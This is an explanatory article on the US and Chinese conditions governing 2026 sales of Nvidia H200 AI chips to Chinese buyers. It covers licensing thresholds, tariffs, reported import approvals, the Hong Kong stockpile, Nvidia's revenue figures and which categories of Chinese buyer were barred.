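# The conditions China placed on buying Nvidia H200 chips in 2026

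## The H200 and the two permissions a sale needs

The H200 is a processor that the American company Nvidia designs for artificial intelligence. It is the most powerful chip in Nvidia's Hopper generation, which the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips have surpassed. In December 2025 the United States agreed to let Chinese companies buy it, after export controls had kept such chips from them since 2022. In January 2026 press reports said that Beijing would let some of those companies buy it on certain conditions. It barred some buyers, told the rest to justify their purchases, and considered making them buy Chinese chips as well. Later reports added limits on how buyers could use the chips, how many they could have and where they could keep them. Almost all the information about China's conditions comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, and no full text of the rules has become public.

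### What the chip does

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. To produce an answer, a computer turns the user's words into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, which takes billions of multiplications for each fragment of a word. An AI chip does many thousands of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. The AI chip also holds the weights in fast memory right beside the processor, so the arithmetic doesn't stall waiting for data.

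Companies use these chips to train AI models and to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. During training, the computer makes a prediction, measures the error, adjusts every weight in the model to reduce it, and repeats this over trillions of fragments of text. Training needs thousands of chips working together for weeks and depends most on computing speed. Inference can run on far fewer chips and is usually limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory.

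US export rules measure a chip's computing speed by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000. Two US measures of January 2026, an export rule and a tariff, use TPP together with memory bandwidth. *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the tariff, which covers two narrow bands. The H200 falls in the lower band, and the MI325X, a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, falls in the upper one.

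| US threshold | Computing speed (TPP) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tariff band containing the H200 | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 |
| Tariff band containing the MI325X | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 |
| Ceiling for the eased export rule | below 21,000 | below 6,500 |

A chip that reads 5,000 gigabytes a second needs 14 milliseconds to read all the weights of a model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each. It can therefore give a single user about 70 word-fragments a second, which is comfortably fast, and it can serve many users by sharing each pass through memory among them. Training the same model on 10 trillion fragments takes, by a common rule of thumb, six operations per weight per fragment, or 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations in all. A chip with a TPP of 16,000 that achieves 40% of its peak speed would need about 330 years. Ten thousand such chips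 would need about 12 days if communication between them took no time.

This is why the number of chips matters so much, and why the H200 appeals to companies that already own weaker ones. The H20, which Nvidia made for China to fit earlier US limits, kept fast memory but gave up most of the computing speed, so it suits inference much better than training. When Beijing moved to allow some H200 purchases in July 2026, analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". The Institute for Security and Technology, in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, likewise expects the H200 to help Chinese companies make up for a shortage of computing power when they train their most advanced models.

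### A licence is not a delivery

A Chinese company needs permission from both the US and China to buy an H200. The seller must hold an export licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), without which Nvidia cannot lawfully ship the chips. The buyer must have China's import approval, or the chips stop at the Chinese border. Neither government has committed to approving a sale because the other has.

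The US can approve far more chips for sale than China lets in. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced the release of the US licensing records (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Reuters reported that sellers had asked to ship over 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the Commerce Department had approved 879,000, about a quarter (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). Yet in mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In November Reuters reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.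 By then, several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

Licence figures are therefore a poor measure of how many of the chips China has. Chris McGuire, a former US official, complained in the same Reuters report on the licensing records that over 30% of the chips "sent to China" had gone to companies on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies. That percentage is right for the chips approved for sale, since Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD together account for 272,000 of the 879,000, but Reuters could not establish how many of the approvals had led to shipments.

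The seller also has to accept the terms. In February 2026 the US government was willing to let ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, buy H200s, but Nvidia had not agreed to the customer checks required by the licence, according to a Reuters report summarised in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026). In November Nvidia stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October and had no current plans to send more. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

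### The American terms

President Donald Trump announced the change of policy on social media on 8 December 2025, writing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China and that 25% would go to the United States. He did not explain what the 25% was a share of or who would pay it. The National's *US to sell H200 chips to China, Trump says* (2025) called the meaning unclear, while Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) described the payment as a surcharge. Trump also said that China's president, Xi Jinping, had responded positively, but this was Trump's account of a conversation and did not commit any Chinese agency to letting the chips in.

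The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into law on 13 January 2026, with effect from 15 January. Until then it had reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse unless the applicant could persuade it otherwise. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces this with case-by-case review for chips below the ceiling in the table above, though officials may still refuse. The presumption of denial still applies to applicants who neither supply the required certifications nor commit to supplying them before export.

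Several of the certifications protect American customers. The seller must show that exports to China will not delay any US order or take factory capacity away from chips of the same or a more advanced kind for US users. The total computing performance of a given chip exported to China and Macau also may not exceed 50% of the total shipped to customers for use in the United States, counted from the chip's first US deliveries up to the date of the application. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s in the United States, for example, it could export up to 500,000. All buyers in China share this allowance, which grows as US sales grow. To export all 879,000 approved chips, sellers would need to have delivered at least 1.76 million of the same models to American customers.

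The seller must also confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, and pass on to BIS a description of how the buyer screens its own customers. This screening matters because many buyers are cloud companies, which rent out computing power, and renting an H200 over the internet gives most of the benefit of owning it. The seller therefore has to list the buyer's intended remote users in China and six other countries, including Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out its chips must commit not to pass the weights of models trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. BIS also wants a description of the buyer's physical security. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that all of this is hard to audit once the chips are in China.

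An independent laboratory must also test every shipment before it leaves the United States, although it need only test a sample from each batch. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale. It confirms that the chip's computing speed, memory and data connections are no better than the application states. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) describes the purpose as verifying "performance and security", but under the rule the laboratory certifies only technical capabilities. A Chinese official worried about hidden functions in the chip would learn little from such a certificate.

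The testing requirement also helps explain the 25%. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the eased policy covers only exports from the United States, and shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial. The chips therefore have to enter the United States first, and on 14 January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on chips in the two bands imported for anything other than a list of exempt, mostly domestic uses. On a chip with a declared value of $20,000, for example, the importer would pay $5,000. Mayer Brown reads the tariff as carrying out the December promise in substance, though it is not specific to China and also applies to chips that pass through the United States on their way to other foreign customers. Neither the rule nor the tariff sets how the importer and the Chinese buyer should share the cost.

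A limit for each buyer came later and does not appear in the rule. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported in March that officials were discussing a cap of 75,000 H200s per company, with AMD's MI325 chips counting towards it. Reuters gave the same figure in May, as a limit on approved buyers. In August the Financial Times put the limit at up to 100,000, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) gives the same figure. Neither number fits all the licensing records. Alibaba's 75,000 matches the lower one, but Tencent's 150,000 is twice that. Two sellers may have held licences for the same order, or officials may have meant the cap to apply to chips delivered rather than chips licensed, but the published totals do not show whether either explanation is correct.

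US licensing also depends on where the chips are located. The January rule kept the presumption of denial for exports to Chinese companies' data centres abroad. Another rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with Chinese parents. US export controls count Hong Kong as part of China, which matters once Beijing starts telling buyers to keep their chips there.

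### The H20 precedent and the Chinese agencies

The H20 had recently shown that Washington's consent might not be enough for a sale. In 2025 the United States imposed an effective ban on sales of the chip to China and then reversed it. That August, Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Chinese authorities had sent notices over several weeks to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20. The notices were firmest about government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. The H20 was therefore legal to export, and China had announced no general ban on it, but companies had reason to think that buying it would displease the authorities.

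China applied the same kind of informal guidance to the H200 and added formal barriers. Four Chinese bodies are involved. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's economic planning ministry, reportedly decides on purchases case by case. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is responsible for policy towards the domestic chip industry, which stands to lose orders when companies buy from Nvidia. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates data and network security, and in 2025 it summoned Nvidia over alleged hidden access in the H20. Customs can stop a shipment at the border even if everyone else has approved it, though it does not choose which companies get chips. Within days of the new US rule, Mayer Brown was citing reports that customs had temporarily halted clearance of the H200. Officials had also reportedly called companies to meetings and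 told them not to buy the chip unless necessary.

It is unclear how much say the industry ministry and the cyberspace regulator have over any single purchase. Chinese buyers have had to rely on what officials say in meetings, whereas American exporters can look up the paragraph of the rules that their applications must satisfy. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by July 2026 Chinese buyers had to ask for permission and state how many chips they wanted and why, and that the government was still deciding how many to allow.

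## What "approved" meant in practice

On 28 January 2026, Reuters reported that China had approved its first H200 imports, in a story published by TRT World as *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026). Four weeks later, a US official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In May, the company still had no revenue from the chip in China. All of this can be true because reporters and officials used "approved" for several different steps before delivery.

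### Import approval and what resembles it

Import approval is a decision by the Chinese government that a particular company may buy a particular number of H200s and bring them into mainland China. A company has this approval if its chips, with their US paperwork in order, would clear customs without further agreement from any Chinese official.

No law or regulation on the H200 has come to light, so there is no known published text that defines approval for all importers. Global Trade Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of government trade measures, dates the restriction to 14 January 2026 and describes it as applying to specific firms. It lists the type of measure as "Instrument unclear" and gives no end date, although Reuters reported approvals only two weeks after the restriction began.

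In mid-January, customs authorities told the agents who clear goods for importers that H200s could not enter China, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. An instruction like this stops every shipment at the border, including one that a ministry has already agreed to. Reuters could not establish whether this one covered orders that companies had already placed.

Informal guidance, such as the instruction at the January meetings not to buy unless necessary, influences buyers before they order. One person told Reuters that the officials' wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now", though this might change. A company that ignores guidance breaks no published rule, but it will need the same officials' goodwill for other things. After the guidance against the H20, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that large orders from China "never materialized", and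 blamed geopolitics and growing competition (Motley Fool, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)*, 2025). When guidance works, companies don't order, so there are no refused shipments to count and an outsider cannot easily tell its effect from weak demand.

Approval in principle means that officials have agreed a company may buy but have not settled the quantity, conditions or timing. Bloomberg reported two such stages in January. Bloomberg Law's *China to Approve Nvidia H200 Buying as Soon as This Quarter* (2026) described a plan to allow some imports for selected commercial uses, and Bloomberg reported later that month that companies could prepare orders. The Reuters report of 28 January went further, naming three buyers and a total of more than 400,000 chips. Yet in May, MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) stated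 that Beijing had "yet to formally approve" imports. The Reuters and MLex reports are consistent if the January decision was an approval in principle that officials never completed.

Chinese companies could order H200s without the consent of the US or Chinese government. By December 2025, they had ordered more than two million at around $27,000 each, or about $54 billion in total, according to Reuters' sources. Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, so even with every approval, it could have filled only about a third of those orders from inventory.

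Delivery is complete when the chips reach the buyer on the mainland. A chip in a Hong Kong warehouse is harder to classify. It has left the United States under an American licence, since US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, and Nvidia may already have recorded the sale, but the buyer still cannot install it in a mainland data centre. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

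American approval adds to the confusion. In May, Lokmat Times' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the US had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chips.

### The sequence of events

The table ends with Jensen Huang's testimony to the US Senate on 3 December. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November but was back in the post by then. People's Daily's *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to "comply fully" with U.S. policy* (2026) reported that the hearing dealt partly with alleged smuggling.

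| Date in 2026 | Event | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 7 January | Chinese officials ask some companies to pause H200 orders | The Information |
| 8 January | China plans to approve some imports within the quarter | Bloomberg, in Bloomberg Law |
| 14 January | Customs tells agents that H200s may not enter | Reuters, in The Standard |
| Later in January | Officials let large companies prepare orders | Bloomberg |
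| 28 January | ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent get approval to buy over 400,000 chips | Reuters, in TRT World |
| 24 February | A US official testifies that Nvidia has sold no H200s to China | Bloomberg, in Bloomberg Law |
| March | China grants further approvals | Press reports |
| 14 May | About ten companies have US clearance, but none has received chips | Reuters, in Lokmat Times |
| 20 May | Nvidia leaves China out of its outlook; Beijing has not formally approved imports | MLex |
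| 8 July | Officials tell leading AI companies they may buy limited numbers | The Information, in The Straits Times |
| 14 July | A US official testifies that shipments have begun but are "very few" | Reuters, in AsiaOne |
| August | H200s reach Chinese companies under case-by-case import licences | James |
| 6 November | About 600,000 chips wait in Hong Kong without approval for bulk import | Reuters, in AsiaOne |
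| 17 November | Nvidia announces that it has stopped shipping H200s to China | Reuters, in AsiaOne |
| 3 December | Huang tells senators that Nvidia must comply fully with US policy | Xinhua, in People's Daily |

### Why the January approvals produced no sales

The US side was not ready either. The eased American rule was two weeks old when Reuters reported the Chinese approvals. *NVIDIA (NVDA) confirms it was granted a US licence in February*, a note from the financial news service Newsquawk, describes the licence as covering a small number of H200s for customers in China. If that was Nvidia's first licence, a Chinese company with import approval could not lawfully have received a chip in January. The licence was also too small to cover 400,000 chips. ByteDance, one of the three approved companies, faced another obstacle in February because Nvidia had not accepted the customer checks that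 Washington wanted.

On 24 February David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that no H200s had been sold to China. His statement is good evidence that no sales had taken place, since he helps enforce the controls and was speaking on the record. It does not show which government was holding up the sales.

Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results*, published in February, forecast revenue of $78 billion for the following quarter and assumed no data centre computing revenue from China. At $27,000 each, 400,000 chips would have brought in $10.8 billion, or 14% of the forecast. The February forecast shows only that Nvidia thought the Chinese sales too uncertain to include. In August Nvidia again assumed no such revenue for the coming quarter, but then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips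 to China in that quarter.

By May, the US Commerce Department had cleared Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and others, along with distributors such as Lenovo, which confirmed its approval to Reuters. No chips had arrived, however, and China had become the more obvious obstacle. It had issued further approvals in March, but these had evidently not settled whether the chips could enter the country. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* quotes Kress telling investors that licences existed but "we are uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country".

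Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told a Senate hearing that Beijing had not let Chinese companies buy the chips, because it wanted to keep their investment in the domestic industry. Lutnick had an interest in this explanation, since his department administers the American conditions. Reuters reported that the American certifications and the detour through US territory were still obstacles, and that Chinese companies had become cautious after guidance from Beijing.

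One of Reuters' sources added that the State Council, China's cabinet, had recently issued two regulations on supply chain security, which had prompted officials across the government to look for foreign dependencies in critical technology and remove them. If so, this plausibly explains how the January approvals lost their force without being revoked. Officials who were now supposed to reduce reliance on foreign technology had good reason not to process H200 applications.

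The reporting therefore suggests that a missing or very small US licence held up purchases early in the year, and that Chinese reluctance did so by May. There is no good evidence that any large buyer had both US and Chinese permission for the same chips before the summer.

### Nvidia's figures after July

Nvidia's revenue is the best available check on how many chips it sold, because a listed company can face legal penalties for misleading its investors. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 26 August, Kress said that H200 products for customers in China made up less than 1% of data centre revenue in the quarter ending in July. Data centre revenue was $89 billion, so these products brought in less than $890 million, which at $27,000 a chip is fewer than 33,000 chips.

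In the next quarter, the $2.4 billion was about 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data centre revenue that Nvidia reported, and enough to buy about 89,000 chips. The conversion to chips is rough because Nvidia did not publish the price it charged Chinese buyers, and some of the revenue may have come from complete systems.

Kress announced the end of shipments on 17 November without giving a reason. Several explanations are possible, and the evidence does not establish that Beijing caused the halt. Beijing was still withholding approval for large imports, but Washington had also issued new export rules a day earlier, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) pointed out. Nvidia had just set up a board committee on national security and trade, and in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) its new chair,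 Harvey Jones, said that national security was bringing major changes to the company's market. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to stop. Kress had said in August that H200 sales to China lowered the company's profit margin, at a time when it could not make enough chips to meet demand elsewhere.

The halt had not visibly ended by early December. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator, reports that the outlook for the current quarter again assumes no data centre computing revenue from China. On 2 December, ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) described Huang as "standing firm" on selling chips to China. This is his view of the policy, not an announcement that shipments will resume.

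### How far to trust the reports

The main claims about China's decisions rest on between one and three unnamed people each.

| Claim | People behind it | Later evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customs refuses H200s (14 January) | Three | Nvidia made no sales for months, but at first it also lacked US licences |
| China approves H200 purchases (28 January) | Three, of whom two gave the figure of over 400,000 | No sales by 24 February and no formal approval by May |
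| China will allow limited purchases (8 July) | Two | Nvidia's revenue rose and some chips arrived |
| 600,000 chips are waiting in Hong Kong (6 November) | Two | Hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue |
| Several companies have about 10,000 chips each (6 November) | One | Compatible with Nvidia's revenue |

Reuters described its January customs sources as "briefed on the matter" and most of the others as "familiar with the matter". Neither phrase means that the source attended a meeting or saw a document. The person who told Reuters how severe the officials' wording was seems to have been fairly close to events, but could have heard about the wording from a colleague.

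Chinese ministries have neither confirmed nor denied the main reports. The customs administration, the industry ministry and the NDRC had not responded when Reuters published its January story on the customs instruction. The industry and commerce ministries had not responded when Reuters reported the approvals two weeks later, and the industry ministry and the NDRC did not respond in November. After the July report, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, said that China's position on US chip exports had been consistent and that the country favoured cooperation. The statement did not address whether companies could now buy the chips.

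Many of the articles repeat another outlet's reporting, so they don't add evidence. The Standard, TRT World, AsiaOne and Lokmat Times all relayed Reuters reports, and the July story in The Straits Times is Bloomberg's summary of a report by The Information. A reader could find dozens of articles on the January approvals that all rely on the same three people.

However, there is some corroboration for the mid-January restrictions. The Information reported on 13 January that officials would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as research with universities. The same week, a Reuters source said that officials were discussing exemptions for research and universities. The two outlets may have been talking to some of the same people.

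Bloomberg was partly right when it reported on 8 January that China would approve some imports as soon as that quarter. Reuters reported approvals within three weeks, but no chips arrived in the quarter. The customs instruction issued in between does not necessarily contradict Bloomberg's report. Officials may have been blocking unapproved chips at the border while they decided which purchases to allow, or different agencies may have disagreed.

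The 400,000 figure is less reliable as a measure of how many chips China would let in. In July The Information reported that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000. If the January approvals had still been in force, three companies would already have had permission to buy more than twice that many, so those approvals had either lapsed or never been final. Reuters' sources may well have accurately reported what officials told the companies, but "approved to buy, subject to further decisions" would have been a safer description than "approved".

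The 600,000 chips reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong would be worth $16.2 billion at $27,000 each. Nvidia's figures for the two quarters from May to October allow for less than $3.3 billion of licensed H200 sales to China, or fewer than about 122,000 chips at that price. Nvidia might still own many of the chips and so not have recorded a sale. Distributors might have bought them through companies in other countries, so that the revenue did not count as Chinese. The two people who gave Reuters the figure might also have been wrong. The 600,000 figure is best treated as an estimate, with the chips' ownership unclear, until a company or customs office publishes something firmer.

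### Why officials leave the rules unpublished

Because the rules were unpublished, officials could change them without repealing a regulation or explaining the change publicly. In January one of Reuters' sources expected the restrictions to shift "should things evolve", and within two weeks Reuters was reporting approvals. Officials could also let ByteDance buy while another applicant waited, without publishing a standard that either company could check its own case against.

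Leaving the restrictions unannounced may also have diplomatic advantages. Reuters raised the possibility that the January measures were a bargaining tactic in talks with Washington. Officials can easily relax an unannounced import ban as part of a deal, and if the talks fail, they have not backed down in public. World Trade Organization rules also generally prohibit import bans and quotas and require governments to publish their trade regulations. A government that challenges an unwritten restriction must first prove that the restriction exists. There is no direct evidence that either consideration drove Beijing's decision.

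Buyers bear much of the cost of waiting for approval. At the end of January other companies were joining the queue, and Reuters could not find out what criteria officials were using. A company in the queue cannot tell whether a smaller order or a better explanation would help, and it has to decide whether to reserve electricity and data centre space for chips that may never come. Meanwhile, if an H200 is useful for five years, a $16.2 billion stockpile in Hong Kong loses about $270 million of its value every month, whoever owns it.

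Scarcity also raises prices on the mainland. One person told Reuters that by the end of October sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price of a year earlier, but there is no record of a sale. *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a firmer figure, citing a university procurement result of 21 October that lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. At about 6.5 yuan to the dollar, that is roughly $67,000 a card, or two and a half times the price Reuters reported for Chinese companies' orders in December 2025.

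Some buyers turned to intermediaries and indirect routes, and three people told Reuters that small quantities of the chips had come in that way. The largest companies also looked for substitutes. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with US export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. These were also orders rather than deliveries, and China had published no rule on whether the cards would be allowed in.

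## Barred buyers and the security reasons given

Bloomberg's *China to approve Nvidia H200 chip purchases as soon as 1Q*, published on 8 January 2026, gives the fullest account of the buyers Beijing planned to exclude. Officials were preparing to let local companies buy the H200 for "select commercial use". Because of security concerns, they would bar it from the military, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises. The article compares this to measures China had taken against Apple devices and the memory chips of the American company Micron. The comparison seems to be Bloomberg's own, since the article does not attribute it to the officials or to the people who described their plans.

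Chinese officials would still review an application from one of these organisations case by case, so "barred" is a little too strong. Other buyers also need case-by-case approval, but a state-owned company would have to overcome a presumption against it, much like the presumption of denial that American officials used to apply to all such exports to China.

The account came from an unstated number of unnamed people and described a plan. Later reports support it in part. *China approves import of high-end Nvidia AI chips after weeks of uncertainty*, drawing on the South China Morning Post, reported that the first batch would probably go to big technology companies that urgently needed the chip, and that access for state-backed firms, including telecom operators, would probably stay tightly restricted. The first reported recipients, in August, were ByteDance and Tencent, both private, according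 to *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). This fits the reported ban but does little to confirm it, because private companies had placed the largest known orders and would probably have received chips first anyway.

### What the four groups cover

The military has the clearest legal boundary of the four groups. China's National Defence Law defines the armed forces as the People's Liberation Army, the People's Armed Police and the militia. Most large weapons makers fall outside that definition but are state-owned, so the ban on state enterprises would cover them. Private companies that supply the army and universities that do military research belong to neither group.

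The term "sensitive government agencies" has no public definition. It implies that some agencies are not sensitive, but nobody has said which. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, almost certainly counts. A local tax office is harder to classify because its work is routine but it holds the accounts of every business in the area. Officials could have borrowed the category from Chinese secrecy law, which has special rules for departments that handle state secrets, but no report connects those rules to the H200.

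Bloomberg wrote that it was unclear what Beijing would count as critical infrastructure. The closest official term is "critical information infrastructure". The *Critical Information Infrastructure Security Protection Regulations* (2021), in force since September 2021 and translated by Stanford's DigiChina project, define it as important networks and information systems whose destruction, failure or loss of data could gravely harm national security, the economy, people's livelihoods or the public interest. The listed sectors include telecommunications, energy, transport, water, finance, public services, online government and the defence industry.

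The definition applies to systems, so a bank's payment network may qualify while its staff training website does not. Each sector's regulator writes its own identification rules. It must consider how important a system is to the sector's core work, how much harm a failure or leak would do, and how far it would spread to other sectors. It then notifies the operator and the Ministry of Public Security. The regulations do not require anyone to publish the result, so an outsider generally cannot look up whether a given company operates such a system. DigiChina's *After 5 Years, China’s Cybersecurity Rules for Critical Infrastructure Come Into Focus* (2021) noted that companies had waited since the passage of the Cybersecurity Law to learn who would count.

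The published law also does not ban foreign equipment. Operators must give priority to "secure and reliable" products and services, and any purchase that may affect national security must go through a security review. An operator that skips the review faces a fine of between one and ten times the purchase price. For eight H200s at $27,000 each, that would be between $216,000 and $2.16 million. If Bloomberg's account is right, the H200 ban is stricter than the law, because it refuses purchases by default instead of reviewing them.

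Chinese laws define "state-owned enterprise" differently. The 2008 law on state-owned assets covers every company in which the state has invested, even if it holds only a minority stake. The Company Law, as revised in 2023, uses a narrower category, companies that the state wholly owns or controls, which is closer to what Chinese officials usually mean by the term. A 2016 rule on the sale of state assets also covers companies in which a state body holds half or less of the shares, if that body is the largest shareholder and can direct the company through agreements or its articles of association.

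The group is therefore very large and has little to do with secrecy. It includes national oil companies, big banks, distilleries and county-owned firms. Some of these small firms wanted the chip. In July 2025, a company owned by the government of Binhai county, in Jiangsu province, sought 48 servers with 384 H200s, according to a Reuters review of tenders republished by LexisNexis. Under the plan Bloomberg described six months later, such a company would be refused by default, whatever it meant to do with the chips.

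### The precedents

The Micron decision was the most formal of the earlier measures. On 21 May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China announced that Micron's products had failed a security review and barred operators of critical information infrastructure from buying them. Reuters' *China fails Micron's products in security review, bars some purchases* noted that the ban could cover sectors from telecoms to transport and finance. The regulator cited "serious network security risks", but according to the South China Morning Post's *China fails Micron’s products in security review, bars some purchases* it did not specify the risks or the affected products. The US Commerce Department replied that the claims had "no basis in fact", as Axios' *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk* (2023) reported.

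The Micron case is only partly comparable to that of the H200. A named regulator publicly announced the decision against Micron after a review under existing law, and the decision covered one of the four groups Bloomberg reported. Other Chinese companies could keep buying Micron's memory without asking permission.

The limits on Apple devices were much less formal. In September 2023 some central government regulators told their staff in chat groups and meetings not to use iPhones at work, according to Bloomberg's *China's ban on iPhones at some government agencies over security fears* (2023). The restrictions reached beyond ministries, according to a Financial Times report cited by DW. The report's sources were six people at government institutions and state-owned companies, including a nuclear technology company and a hospital.

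A week later Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that China had issued no "laws, regulations or policy documents" banning foreign phones. Mao also mentioned security incidents involving iPhones, according to DW's *China denies reports of ban on iPhones* (2023). The denial and the reports can both be true, because an instruction in a chat group is not a policy document. Officials could likewise deny an H200 ban that does exist. But the Apple measures concerned phones in the workplace, and an employee could still buy an iPhone for home use, while a data centre chip has no comparable private use.

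The August 2025 guidance against the H20, by contrast, depended more on the purpose of the work than on who owned the company. It was firmest about government and national security work, whoever did it. Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions* reports that the guidance steered state-backed bodies and infrastructure projects away from the H20, and that buyers cancelled many contracts as a result.

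In November 2025 two people told Reuters that Chinese regulators had also ordered new data centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove the foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects individually (Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, 2025). The sources did not identify the regulator that gave the order, and it was unclear whether the rule applied nationwide or only in some provinces. The cyberspace regulator and the NDRC did not respond to Reuters, and no official text is known, so the evidence for this rule is about as strong as the evidence for the H200 conditions.

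If the restriction on foreign chips in state-funded data centres does apply nationwide, it may exclude more H200s than the list of barred buyers does. Reuters found from government tenders that AI data centre projects had received over $100 billion in state funding since 2021, and that most data centres in China had received some. One of the suspended projects belonged to a private technology company in a northwestern province, which had planned to use Nvidia chips. Such a company would qualify as a private commercial buyer under the criteria Bloomberg reported, but it would have nowhere to install its H200s unless it had a building that received no state money or was already well advanced.

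### Hard cases

Bloomberg's wording leaves open whether the ban depends on who buys the chip or who uses it. When the buyer is a cloud company, the user is often someone else.

| Case | If the ban follows the buyer | If the ban follows the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A private cloud company buys H200s and runs a state bank's systems on them | Allowed | Barred |
| A state telecom operator rents H200s from a private company | Allowed | Barred |
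| A state telecom operator buys H200s and rents them to a private start-up | Barred | Allowed |
| A private company with a small state shareholder buys H200s for itself | Allowed | Allowed |
| A defence university buys two H200s for its management school | Unclear | Unclear |

The private cloud company is the most important of these, because Alibaba and Baidu already provide computing to many state firms and government agencies. If the ban applies only to buyers, a state bank can still use H200s by renting them, which defeats most of the ban's security purpose. If it also applies to users, Alibaba would have to keep its state customers off machines with H200s, and officials would need a way to check. The 2021 regulations partly answer this, because they cover services as well as products. A bank that operates critical information infrastructure would need a security review before renting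 computing power that might affect national security, even if the H200 ban did not mention renting.

A cloud company could also get around the problem by training a model on H200s with its own data, then running the finished model for the bank on Chinese chips. The bank's records would never pass through an American processor. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times proposed much the same division of labour in December 2025, under the old slogan of "walking on two legs", though they were thinking more about chip supply than about protecting bank data.

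A state telecom operator is in a weaker position than the bank's cloud provider because it belongs to two barred groups. It is a state-owned enterprise, and telecommunications is among the first sectors listed in the 2021 definition. The operator could rent H200s without buying or importing them, but officials who wanted the chip kept "from" such companies would hardly accept that as compliance. China's telecom operators also sell cloud computing, so a ban on their purchases would stop a private start-up from renting H200s from them, although the start-up could use the same chip if Alibaba owned it.

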